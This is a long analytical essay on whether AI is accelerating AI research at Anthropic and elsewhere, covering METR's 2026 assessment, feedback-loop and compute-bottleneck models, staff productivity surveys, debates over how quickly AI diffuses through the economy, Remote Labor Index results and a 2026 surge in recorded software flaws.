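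If Anthropic's best model had started improving at 1.9 times the old rate in October 2025, it would have been about 6 points above the old trend line by April 2026, almost exactly where Mythos Preview was, and about 12 points above it by the following October. Mythos Preview's score alone was therefore not enough to distinguish a faster rate from a single step. At the time, a single step looked more likely because Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both close to the old line.

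Unreleased models have since made a faster trend look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the argument for one step at Mythos Preview and no other change fails once Anthropic's internal models are included, though he accepts that it can be made from public models alone. Including the internal models also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. 机器之心 describes three of these models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

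METR warns that the acceleration could look larger than it was if Anthropic had tuned its models to the benchmarks, or because the company's earlier progress had been comparatively slow. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Scores on Epoch AI's public index have also moved above their earlier trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from the 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, extended from June, reaches about 167.5 in November, so Fable 5.2 was between five and six months ahead of that trend. Its lead over competitors was much shorter, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it about a week later.

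METR's time horizons changed less. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported results from a new set of tasks that included much longer ones. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure is not comparable with the earlier one for Opus 4.6 because the new tasks are harder. The doubling time is only slightly shorter than the four months METR had found before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

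High scores have been a poor guide to performance in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from index scores with the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. METR's November update also included work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

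## AI systems doing AI research

AI models can write code, run experiments and propose changes to how developers train the next model, so an improvement in AI may speed up work on whichever part of the system lags. In electrification, by contrast, better generators did not help engineers design transformers any faster, and every fix to the system depended on how fast people could think and build.

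### The feedback loop

The usual model of this process follows A, the efficiency of a developer's algorithms. If A doubles, the developer needs half as much compute for the same capability. In simplified form:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β

Here E is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the starting pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below one because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once algorithms are four times as efficient, the same effort improves them at half the old rate.

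As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as a company can hire. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles too. The extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

The table gives one run on each side of this threshold. In both, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes six months.

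| Doubling of A | Ideas get harder slowly (β = 0.4) | Ideas get harder quickly (β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| 5th | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |
| 10th | 1.7 months | 20.9 months |
| All ten | 35 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings make the algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. In the accelerating run, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after 46 months. Real algorithms must reach some limit before that, so the formula is useful only for the early part of the run. In the slowing run, AI also does all the research, but each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

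Nobody has good measurements of λ and β for AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* cites work by Erdil and colleagues, who thought λ might exceed β but had only imperfect and mixed evidence.

### Can software improve without more chips?

Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, have made the best-known case that software alone could drive a sharp acceleration. Once AI can do a researcher's job, a developer can run very many copies of it on chips it already owns. Better algorithms then let the developer run more copies, or cleverer ones, on the same chips, without waiting for a new memory factory or power line.

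The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need compute. If a company has ten times as many researchers and the same chips, each researcher can run only a tenth as many experiments. Suppose research effort is a weighted geometric mean of labour and compute, with exponent s on labour. With a fixed stock of chips, progress then accelerates only if s × λ is larger than β.

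This can turn the accelerating run above into a slowing one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, uses a similar formula for technology in general and sets s at 0.7, because labour accounts for around 70% of American spending on research and development. With that value, s × λ is 0.42, just above the β of 0.4, and each doubling is only about 1% shorter than the last. If s is 0.55 instead, s × λ is 0.33 and progress slows.

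A weighted geometric mean still assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If labour and compute are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one in the earlier formula for lagging parts, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort. The loop can then run away only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* calls that condition fairly implausible because it would make progress run away even with a constant number of human researchers.

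Defenders of the software argument reply that better researchers waste less compute, because they can choose experiments more carefully and use small tests to predict what would happen in a large model. How far this can go depends partly on the elasticity.

### Estimates of substitution

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tries to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily use compute in place of people, it should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. Compute did get much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and people good substitutes.

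But frontier models grew throughout the period, so researchers who had to test ideas at close to full size needed more compute for each test every year. If chips become half as expensive while the largest model takes four times as much compute, a near-frontier experiment costs twice as much. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate, counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to staff while labour's share of spending fell, as one would expect if researchers need experiments and cannot replace them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

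The two results disagree because they rest on different assumptions about what an experiment is. Raw compute is the better measure if small tests predict the behaviour of large models well, while the number of frontier-sized experiments is better if researchers have to test near the frontier.

The data are too weak to decide between them. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that their near-zero estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

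Later calculations mostly assume an elasticity instead of estimating one. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, combined labour and compute in a weighted geometric mean, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. He thought a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 was somewhat plausible. His formula has an elasticity of one, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two results but does not reconcile them.

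The next table gives the gain in research effort if compute stays fixed and labour increases, with equal weights on the two.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0 | None | None | None |

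Elasticities of 0.8 and one are hard to tell apart while AI gives researchers a tenfold boost or less, but they lead to very different results when the boost is a hundredfold. Speed-ups measured before full automation are therefore a poor guide to what would happen after it.

### Anthropic's staff survey

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a survey in which staff estimated that the model made them roughly four times as productive. But the company estimated that its overall progress was well under twice as fast as before. It thought that for overall progress to double, AI would have to help staff about ten times as much as it did at the time.

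In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt criticised both figures. A fourfold uplift could mean that AI helps as much as everyone doing everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that AI helps as much as having four times as many staff, which would be much less useful. Or it could mean that this week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. This is an even weaker claim, because people use AI for many things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. Anthropic did not publish the question it asked. On the first meaning, Greenblatt's low-confidence guess was an uplift of about 1.55 times.

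He also thought that Anthropic had set the bar for doubled progress far too high. With his exponents, a true fourfold speed-up of labour makes algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and a third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take a labour speed-up of about 5.3, compared with the roughly 40 that Anthropic's statement implied. By the same formula, a labour speed-up of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast.

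Anthropic's figure is still possible if a shortage of compute limits its researchers much more than Greenblatt assumes. Labour's exponent would have to be about 0.25 for a fortyfold speed-up to only double overall progress. Anthropic had not published a model to support this, and Greenblatt's exponents are also judgements.

METR had found similar faults in an earlier survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed to its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by about as much. Those tools are now obsolete, but the trial is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

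### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is better evidence than a survey, although outsiders cannot check much of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

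METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how closely those gains carry over to other work. AP (2026) made a broader claim, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

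The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. When METR included models from all developers, it found a 1.4-fold acceleration. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

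The reasons for the 80% figure are mostly secret. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and its redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose that information had been redacted. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. During talks with Anthropic, one member of the team received a job offer from the company, which they declined. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

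Anthropic's public statements had been less complete. Its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

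### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by considerably more. Cotra (2026) estimates the researchers' speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is a colleague of METR's assessors but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, so algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. The factor would be closer to 2 if nearly all progress comes from algorithms. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and compute has not grown any faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

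Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so a developer needs ever more research effort to keep up the higher pace. Anthropic's human staff, however, grows at much the same rate as before. Cotra thinks that after several months at this pace, each researcher may need to get about ten times as much done in a day. She calls the figure very uncertain, but it is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff have informally reported from internal models.

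Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that such calculations overstate AI's contribution. A company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but this does not rule out growth in compute for experiments. With Greenblatt's exponents, for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must be 5.3 times as fast if there is no extra compute, but only 2.5 times as fast if compute for experiments grows in proportion to labour. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

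That is a good objection to Cotra's tenfold estimate. The dispute over AI's share is partly about how to assign credit. If a company buys more chips for its researchers only because AI has made them so productive, AI still helped cause the extra progress. But the objection matters for forecasts, because a developer can multiply its AI labour by improving its software, while factories and its budget limit how fast it can add chips. If the current acceleration has depended on expanding both together, a shortage of chips should slow it.

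Better data on compute would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how a developer allocates its compute, and measures of how much research AI does and how well people oversee it. However, midway through METR's visit, before METR reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

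### The parts that lag

**Compute for experiments** is the easiest bottleneck to identify in advance. AI is already helping a little. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found improvements that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. But better algorithms may not relieve the shortage. If training becomes twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments of the old size, but the developer will also use the new method to train a stronger frontier model. Whitfill and Wu point out that the number of near-frontier experiments then stays the same, because each one still takes as much compute as before. A developer can run more of them only by buying more chips or moving chips from training to research.

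**Research judgement** means deciding which problems and experiments are worth the effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. The electrical industry had a similar difficulty in the early 1890s, when it built larger generators but a low load factor kept prices high.

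Leaving this work to people limits how much AI can speed up a research project, and the limit depends on the work's share of the total. Suppose every task in the project is necessary and AI does its share instantly. If people have to do 10% of the original work, the project can go at most ten times as fast. At 5% the limit is twenty times, and at 1% it is a hundred. Running more copies of the same model does not raise the limit, because the human share is unchanged.

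*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a formal model in which research tasks are complements. In the model, better technology increases the research that a given amount of compute can do and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Each 1% improvement in technology is assumed to reduce this human-only share by a fixed percentage, so the share shrinks gradually. Because the model assumes a gradual decline, it is a poor test of whether the last human tasks will be automated gradually or all at once.

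AI is probably speeding up this repair less than it speeds up coding. A developer can grade a piece of code within seconds, but may need months of expensive experiments to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. More AI labour shortens the time spent on writing and analysis, but not the time spent running large experiments.

**Checking results** may be the most stubborn obstacle. AI research has an advantage over most fields because a developer can quickly measure a new model's pretraining loss and benchmark scores, but these measures are stand-ins for what the developer wants. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software.

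Reed argues that this limits what automated research can achieve outside coding and AI research. Models improve at what they can practise, and most work has no large record of people doing it, only texts about it. He compares the result to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. AI could in principle simulate the missing practice, but it could not check whether the simulation was right. Some of the information does not exist until real customers make choices. On this view, a company could automate all its AI research and still have to deploy its models in the economy for them to learn most other jobs.

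The argument has weaknesses. Leading developers already have many customers, so they are not isolated from the world, and a model that could learn a new job from a few examples would need far less practice. Reed replies that nobody can tell a good method of learning on the job from a bad one without testing it on a varied set of real problems. That seems right, but a developer may need only enough problems to find a good method, which is far less than practice at every job. Reed's account also does not settle how dangerous an AI could become if it were superhuman mainly at coding and AI research.

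METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. That analysis bears more directly than any index score on whether AI has a reverse salient. The finding is compatible with all three lags above, because a scarce input can reduce the gain from extra AI labour for a long time while progress still accelerates.

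### Acceleration without a jump

A developer can progress much faster than before without any single model being a discontinuity. Suppose it releases a model every two months and has doubled its pace, so that each model brings four months of progress at the old rate. Each model is then only two months ahead of what the old trend would have predicted from the previous one. After a year, the developer is a year ahead of its old trend. Even in the accelerating run at the start of this section, the tenth doubling takes about seven weeks, and efficiency rises continuously during that time.

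People outside the company may see more abrupt progress. If Anthropic kept its best model private for six months while progressing at twice the old pace, its next release could bring what would once have been a year of progress all at once. Progress inside the company would have been smooth, and the jump would come from the timing of the release.

METR's results fit Christiano's expectation that AI would be mediocre at AI research before it was excellent. AI seems to have sped up Anthropic's work well before it could do the most important parts alone. This is evidence against a version of abrupt takeoff in which AI has little effect on research until the last human task is automated. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's argument. In a nuclear pile where each fission sets off half a further fission on average, each starting fission produces a total of two (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and the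 reaction still dies out. At nine-tenths, the total is ten. The feedback loop of AI improving AI research should therefore give a visible boost whether it stays below the critical point or is approaching it.

Progress was gradual but still surprised some researchers. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

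One year of faster growth is not enough to tell whether the speedup is compounding. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, the next six months will bring a year of progress at the old pace. If the pace rises steadily from two to four times the old rate over the coming year, those six months will bring a year and a quarter. The difference is about 3 points on Anthropic's index, which the uncertainty in a single model's score could easily obscure. After twelve months the gap would be about 14 points and easy to detect, but by then Anthropic would already have made three years of progress at the old pace.

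## How AI capability reaches users

A new model has little effect on society until people outside the laboratory can use it, and often not until they have changed how they work. The steps in between take anywhere from hours to years, so the effects of AI can arrive much later than the capability behind them. In a few fields, however, the effects have arrived faster than people could respond.

### From a trained model to changed work

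A developer's own staff can use a new model as soon as training produces a working version. Before releasing it, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities and builds safeguards, which can take weeks or months. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. Later that year it launched Claude Fable 5, which it called a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. It suspended access to Fable 5 for a time, then restored it.

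The developer also needs chips to run the model for customers. It can load a model onto spare chips within hours, but if it has none, it may have to wait for a new data centre. It can then very quickly open a programming interface, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model and receives replies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, software developers reach that model by putting its name, "claude-fable-5-2", in their requests. Customers can also use it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where many companies already have accounts.

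To use AI, most people need a product, such as a chatbot or an accounting program with AI built in. Many employers also have to change how they organise work. An insurer that wants AI to settle claims must decide who checks the decisions and who is liable for mistakes, and a regulator may have to agree.

| Step | Rough time | What usually sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Hours to days | Whether the model works |
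| Safety review | Weeks to months | Testing and building safeguards |
| Cloud capacity | Hours on spare chips, years for a new site | Construction, power and chip supply |
| Programming interface | Hours to days | Very little |
| Product | Days for a chatbot, months for a specialised tool | Design and reliability |
| Reorganised workplace | Years | Habits, contracts, liability and law |

### AI as normal technology

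The best-known argument that the slow steps will limit AI's impact is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *Lab vs. Life* summarises the four stages they describe. Invention produces new methods and models, and innovation turns them into products. People and firms then start using the products (adoption), and organisations, laws and customs change to suit them (diffusion). Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.

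In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that AI's effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's confidence in their view.

Safety is one reason institutions adopt AI slowly. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new tools slowly. Institutions can also be slow when the benefits of change are plain. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

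The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed every human at chess after about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took two decades, because developers had to put cars on real roads to find out what went wrong, improve them and try again. If most work is more like driving than chess, AI cannot learn to do it until employers start using AI for that work.

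Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, illustrates organisational change with the electrification of factories, the case that Paul David made famous. IMF (2025) adds that a new technology can also be slow to raise productivity because the industries using it are a small part of the economy. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that this was why steam power raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830.

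Newer research makes the electrical analogy less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. *Powering Up Productivity* compares American industries and counties between 1890 and 1940 by how much energy each industry needed and how close each county was to an early hydroelectric plant. It finds that electricity quickly raised output per worker, and that investment and reorganisation soon followed. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* finds that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified between 1905 and 1926 became more productive than those who did not.

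These findings are compatible with slow growth in the national figures, since few factories had electric power at first. But they suggest that the delay had more to do with the spread of cheap power, and less to do with the reorganisation of factories, than David's account implies. Distribution is much less of a problem for AI than it was for electricity.

### Can AI install itself?

Electric companies had to run a wire to every customer, whereas AI reaches people through phones, office computers and cloud services they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers can now put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but they argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because diffusion depends on how many people use the capability, for how long and for what.

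Their most striking example is that almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. GPT-5, released in 2025, included a switch that automatically chose the right kind of model, and the use of reasoning models rose dramatically. This weakens the example as evidence that people are slow to change their habits, because the obstacle had been a menu, which a change to the product removed.

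A more important dispute is whether AI can fit itself into an organisation. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that skilled immigrants join an economy without decades of adjustment, and that AI as capable as a person would be easier to take on than a new employee. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could copy an AI worker it already trusted. He says people use slow diffusion to excuse models that cannot yet do the job.

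The comparison leaves out the contracts, insurance and professional licences that employers already have, all designed for people. A hospital that hires a doctor, for example, knows whom to hold responsible. AI could write software to connect itself to an old records system, but it could not pass the law that would let it sign prescriptions. Ethan Mollick similarly argues in One Useful Thing that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, companies would still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait, so the rate of approval would become the limit.

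Revenue can partly test whether AI adoption is limited mainly by what models can do or by slow institutions. If ability is the main limit, sales should jump as models improve, whereas slow institutions would hold sales back however capable the models were. In December 2025 Patel estimated that AI laboratories' revenue was about one ten-thousandth of what he expected from human-level AI. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in the year to the first half of 2026, which favours Patel's view that ability is the main limit. However, programmers probably account for much of the demand, and they can adopt a tool without asking many other people.

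Adopting AI brings difficulties even in software. Willison (2026), in *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*, quotes the engineer Charity Majors, who saw sudden leaps from teams that committed to working with AI. Majors also thought the sceptics were right to worry about teams shipping code faster than engineers could read it.

### How many people use AI, and how much

Estimates of adoption vary widely because they count different things. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Both figures are now old, but the gap between them shows that the number of users is a poor measure of how much work is affected.

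Figures on doctors show the same problem. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% used a chatbot as a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. In his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander, who helped write the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, cited a different survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that this survey sampled only doctors who already used language models.

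The Week's *Dr. ChatGPT will see you now* quotes Wall Street Journal reporting that 27% of American health systems were paying for commercial AI licences by early 2026. That was triple the rate across the economy, which would therefore be about 9%. These figures leave out people who use free tools or their own accounts, and they count a hospital group the same whether ten or ten thousand of its staff use the licence.

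Still, cautious institutions such as hospitals may not always adopt new technology late. In *AI Is Taking Over Hospitals*, a pathologist who still carries a pager and sends faxes says they have lost count of the generative AI products that administrators have introduced. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved none of them for medical use. Hospitals seem to have moved quickly where they could add AI to existing work without changing who makes the decisions.

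### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could complete whole paid projects rather than answer exam questions. They collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI system received the client's brief and files, and trained human evaluators compared its work with the professional's. A project counted as a success if a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and it met the brief at least as well as the professional's.

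In October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%. Anthropic gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2. With 230 scored projects, the margin of error is about six points either way, too small to explain Fable 5.2's lead.

The last step, from 21.3% to 41.3%, may have been less abrupt than it looks in percentages. It accounts for half of the year's gain in percentage points, but only 29% of the gain on the logarithmic scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the improvement on that scale came while scores were still low enough for a client to ignore.

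The index also leaves out many of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Its designers excluded projects that required physical work or talking to people, and made sure that each brief contained everything needed to do the job. The 41.3% therefore measures what AI can do after somebody has defined the task and collected the files, which in many jobs is a large part of the work.

### Why scores can rise faster than productivity

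Suppose a client gives every 11.5-hour project to AI first, spends an hour checking the result, and has a person redo the failures from scratch. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average project takes 12.2 hours of human time, which is longer than it would take without AI. The client breaks even at 8.7%. At 41.3%, the average falls to about 7.7 hours, a saving of a third. The sixteenfold rise in the success rate has made people about one and a half times as productive on these projects, and AI began to save time only when the rate passed 8.7%.

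The gain then has to spread through the economy. The increase in total output per hour is roughly the share of hours in which people use AI multiplied by the gain in those hours. Narayanan and Kapoor report that 2024 usage figures implied a rise in American labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which corresponds to a 25% gain in the hours when people used AI.

| Share of work hours using AI | Gain in those hours | Gain in total output per hour |
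|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25% | 0.125% |
| 3.5% | 25% | 0.875% |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 30% | 50% | 15% |

If the share rose from 3.5% to 10% over three years, with the same 25% gain, AI would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. American output per hour has grown by roughly 2% a year since the Second World War, but individual years often differ from that by a point or more, so an extra half point would be hard to detect. If AI instead went from 10% of hours to 30% within two years, and the gain in those hours doubled to 50%, it would add about six points a year, which would be obvious.

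The multiplication can also overstate the benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while regulation or other outside limits slow the rest. In a lawsuit, both sides may use AI to produce more documents and neither gains an advantage. Radiology shows the risk of predicting a job's future from its tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, though nobody has identified an ability that explains why.

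Slow productivity growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is improving slowly. *AI is not normal technology* argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. Current productivity figures also cannot settle the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because Yudkowsky expects little economic warning and Christiano's forecast is about a period when growth is much faster than it is today.

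### The gap between internal and public models

A developer can use a model in its own research before customers adopt it. It owns the code, sets the rules and employs people who know how the model works, so it can skip nearly all the slow steps of adoption. Slow diffusion alone therefore does not prevent an abrupt rise in capability, because the developer can be the only user that matters for building the next model.

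Outsiders may also get a weaker version of a model that is already on sale. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to customers it has vetted, and sells Fable 5.2 to everyone. The two scored nearly the same on a test of scientific research, at 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2. But when Fable's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older Opus model usually answers it. The public can therefore get about the same capability as vetted users in most subjects, but much less in the most dangerous ones. Only Anthropic's staff can use its unreleased models.

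Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main limits on AI lie outside the laboratory, where a model cannot remove them by improving its own design. Much depends on whether the skills a model learns inside a company work elsewhere. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asks Narayanan how well training on games, simulations and internal work carries over to messier tasks such as booking flights or making money. She considers this one of the observations that could help decide between their views, but notes that outsiders can't test it properly without knowing the model's training data. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

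The trading firm Citadel Securities, quoted in *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), makes a related argument that AI that speeds up its own development does not also speed up its adoption. This is a good argument against expecting the economy to change as fast as the models do, but it does not establish how fast the models change.

Adoption affects capability by influencing how much developers can justify spending. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that wide use of AI is one of the main ways they justify their spending, and that adoption has to get past court cases, compliance rules and old computer systems. But a developer with chips already installed could make a great deal of progress before slow sales held it back.

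### The surge in software flaws

AI affected computer security very quickly in 2026. Security researchers record publicly known software flaws in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for the year by 13 November. A tracking site, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

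Specialists expected a rise but badly underestimated it. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a mid-year update by forecasters at FIRST, an international association of security teams. CVE entries were already running more than 46% above their original forecast, and they now expected about 66,000 for the year. By mid-November the total was about 50% above that new forecast. The increase was steep but took months. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's monthly counts rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

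VulnCheck's Josh Bressers credits AI with most of the surge. Direct evidence is limited, because people who report a flaw don't have to say how they found it. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) could attribute only 1,061 of the roughly 35,000 flaws recorded in the first half of the year, about 3%, to AI-assisted discovery. FIRST's forecasters also blamed changes in how organisations report flaws. AI is still the most plausible main cause, given the timing and how good models had become at finding flaws.

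The use of AI to find software flaws spread quickly because it avoids most of the slow steps in adoption. A researcher who gets access to a model can use it to search published code the same day, without a company having to reorganise first, and can often prove that a flaw is real by making the program fail. Repair takes longer because the program's maintainers must confirm the report, write a fix that breaks nothing else and release it, and then every organisation that uses the program has to install it.

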